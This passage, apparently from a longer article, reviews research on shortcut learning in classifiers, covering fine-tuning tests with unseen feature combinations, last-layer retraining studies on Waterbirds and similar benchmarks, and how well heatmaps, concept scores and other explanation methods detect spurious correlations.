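In the fine-tuning experiments, naming the intended feature in the prompt, for instance by asking the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain, moved most classifiers towards that feature. With the 27-billion-parameter model, this worked even for lying. However, classifiers relied less on some of the strongest features when the prompt named them. The instruction barely affected the probes' results, although it came before the passage. The activations for the passage hardly changed either, so the instruction affected which feature the fine-tuned model used, with little effect on how it represented the text.

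Adding a third combination to the training data moved nearly every classifier towards the intended feature, and 69% of them got the fourth combination right. In the language example, this could mean adding Spanish prose labelled Y and testing on English code. Classifiers usually failed when the shortcut was more than about 12.7 units stronger than the intended feature, and most of the failures involved behaviours such as lying.

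A classifier that mislabels English code may have learned the rule "X only if the text is both Spanish and code", which fits the training data. A rule based on language alone no longer fits that data, so the error doesn't mean the classifier still uses one. Testing the classifier on code in Portuguese or Japanese would show how it applies the Spanish half of the combined rule.

When two features were about equally strong, the model often learned neither. In about 40% of these runs, it gave the same label to almost every input, including familiar ones. On prose in new languages, a model that always answers Y gives the same answers as one that detects Spanish or one that has learned the intended rule. A matched test can identify the model that always answers Y, because a constant answer is right only half the time there. Training again on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model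 learned, so one model's answers don't always predict what the next model trained on that data will learn.

Which feature the model used sometimes also depended on how the features were paired in training. The model classified by mood after training on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones, but by confidence when the moods were swapped. Assigning each feature a single strength can't explain this reversal, which occurred mostly when the model already represented the two features as related.

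All of these tests used new combinations of familiar values, not unseen values. They show that a classifier relied on language over content, but not whether it learned to detect Spanish or English. Language is one of the few features with a third value to test. Most of the 37 features have only two, such as whether a passage contains the emoji.

The researchers say that an AI system carried out most of the experiments and that they did not review its code in detail. The researcher who wrote the report thinks the overall story is about 80% likely to be right, but that at least one of the conclusions is probably wrong. The main worry is the machine-written passages, which the researchers only spot-checked.

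### Information that a model has but does not use

In the invented example, the probe contained information about content that its answers on Spanish and English text did not show. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found the same in real networks. They took a network pretrained on everyday photographs and trained it further on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird matched its background. Its accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background was 38.4%, worse than guessing.

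When the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, an unseen value, accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 94%, close to the 95.5% for a network trained only on birds against grey. If answers based on the grey background were right half the time, the 6% error rate means that at most about 12% of answers were based on it. The network had learned to recognise the birds (or had kept that ability from its pretraining), but the familiar backgrounds had been overriding it.

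In an early version of the paper, Kirichenko and colleagues also showed that the network's class scores for a picture were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone. The linear probe has the same additive structure, so the method of separating the two effects should work reasonably well for this network too.

Blanking out the spurious feature does not always make it neutral. In another experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. The digit always matched the label in training, and the networks relied on it completely, scoring 0% when the two halves disagreed. The researchers also tested images with a black top half, but warn that the black half may still influence a network's answer. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a black half looks more like a 1. The shortcut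 would then carry over to an unseen value because it resembles a familiar one, and the test would understate what the network learned about coats and dresses.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also used a more direct measure. A typical classifier has many layers that compute features of the input and a final layer that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. They left the earlier layers unchanged and replaced the final layer with a new one trained on a small dataset in which every combination of label and spurious value was equally common. If the new layer classifies well, the earlier layers must already have contained the information it needs. The table gives accuracy on the worst-scoring group before and after this retraining.

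| Task | Spurious feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird | background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair or not | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| How two sentences are related | words such as "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comment or not | mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

The first two rows started from networks pretrained on photographs and the last two from a pretrained language model, but pretraining isn't essential. On coloured digits, the researchers recovered the digit almost as accurately as possible from networks that had scored 0% on the worst group. On the split images, retraining recovered the bottom half even when the digit in the top half had matched every training label, if the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing. It failed when the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck, which is much harder to learn than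 a 0 or 1. It worked for cars and trucks as well when the training data included a few exceptions, where the top digit didn't match the label.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether training methods designed to resist shortcuts make networks learn the intended feature better. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with a method that gives more weight to whichever group is doing worst. After retraining the final layer of both networks, the scores were 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six image and text tasks, the special methods were at most one or two points better than ordinary training after this retraining. They had mostly changed how much weight the network gave each feature, not how well it represented the intended one.

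A low score on unseen values shows what the model used to answer, not everything it represents. To find out whether the model lacks shape information or just relies too much on colour, a researcher could train a new final layer on familiar colours that no longer predict the label, then test it on new colours. If accuracy rises a lot, the network could already recognise the shapes but gave colour too much weight. If it stays low, the shape information may be missing, or it may not survive the change of colour. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a similar test with photographs. After they trained a new final layer on objects with randomly mixed backgrounds, the network also did better on objects in front of paintings.

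The opposite inference fails too, since a classifier built on a pathology model that encodes the medical centre may not use that information.

### How much can a new final layer recover?

Later work has found that the method depends heavily on the data used for retraining. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining helped greatly when the groups were better balanced in the new data than in the old, but didn't help when the imbalance was the same. Their experiments didn't support their initial hypothesis that the benefit came from using images the network had not yet seen. Because the new data has to be better balanced, someone usually has to know the shortcut, or at least find examples where it fails, before the hidden information becomes visible.

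Retraining only the final layer may also leave part of the shortcut in place. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied this method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but that the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit with texture. When an image's texture suggested one object and its shape another, a standard network classified it by shape 21.4% of the time. Training a new final layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

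Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much of the error caused by a shortcut comes from the final layer. They trained pairs of networks in parallel, one on images with the shortcut and one on clean images without it, and let chosen layers learn from the other network's kind of data. Training only the final layer on clean images prevented between 67% and 88% of the extra errors, depending on the dataset and type of network. The rest came from earlier layers, which had lost some information about the intended feature. For one network on Waterbirds, the shortcut raised the error rate from 2.1% to 18.2%, and training the final layer on clean images would have prevented about 11 of those 16 percentage points.

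When retraining a network's last layer fails, the network may still have learned the digit's shape in an earlier layer and lost that information before the output. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, trained linear classifiers on the outputs of earlier layers and compared them with the usual method of retraining the last layer. On coloured digits, the classifier on the best earlier layer was 16.8 points more accurate in one type of network, but only 1.1 points more accurate in another.

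### Can explanation methods find the shortcut instead?

Tests on unseen values require someone to guess which feature to vary. Explanation methods are meant to reveal what a model relies on without that guess. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, tested heatmaps, concept methods and influence methods. Concept methods measure how much an answer depends on a concept that the user specifies, such as stripes. Influence methods rank training images by their effect on an answer.

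The researchers planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs, in each case giving one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Although they were studying explanations, they used a network's answers to test whether it relied on the planted signal. They added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the linked class. They treated the network as relying on the signal if more than 85% switched, and as not relying on it if fewer than 10% did.

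Heatmaps highlighted the hospital tag when the network relied on it, but often also when it didn't. On tagged hand X-rays, the researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag. Depending on the method, the average similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for networks that ignored it. Someone with only one network and one heatmap could easily misjudge whether the network relied on the tag. Heatmaps and concept scores were both poor at detecting the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

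They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. These are the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a planted shortcut.

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
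| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people less confident, but only those who saw concept scores and knew about the possible shortcuts clearly rejected the faulty classifier. Users have to choose which concepts to test, so the method works best for those who already suspect what the shortcut is.

Heatmaps also can't highlight a shortcut's usual value when it is missing from the test image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained on pictures of sheep and cows in which a small added patch marked the sheep. The network often classified sheep without the patch as cows. The paper traces this mistake to regions of the training images, where the patch is visible. The same method should help with a green 3, since the red and blue that shaped the network's response appear only in its training data.

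Recent attempts to automate the search have had mixed results. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested a tool that groups images with similar heatmaps, to collect those classified by a shortcut. It worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the link between the shortcut and the label. Correction methods based on explanations still generally beat the alternatives. The most consistent one generates slightly altered images that change the network's answer and adds them to the training data, so it too relies on varying the input and observing the network's response.

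Sparse autoencoders, a newer option, break a model's activations down into simpler features. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), they have shown promise when the spurious feature is simple, but they often yield nothing useful on data unlike the training data, which includes data with unseen values.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports a method that looks for recurring concepts in explanations of a classifier's answers and describes them in words. The researchers planted five spurious sounds in training data, and classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of the four and raised no false alarms. The fourth was wind, which the method described as a continuous sound. The researchers consider this too vague, but it might accurately describe what the classifier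 learned. If wind was the only continuous sound linked to the label, a rule based on wind and a rule based on continuous sound would both fit the training data. Testing the classifier on steady rain or a running engine, if neither occurred in training, would help to show which rule it learned.
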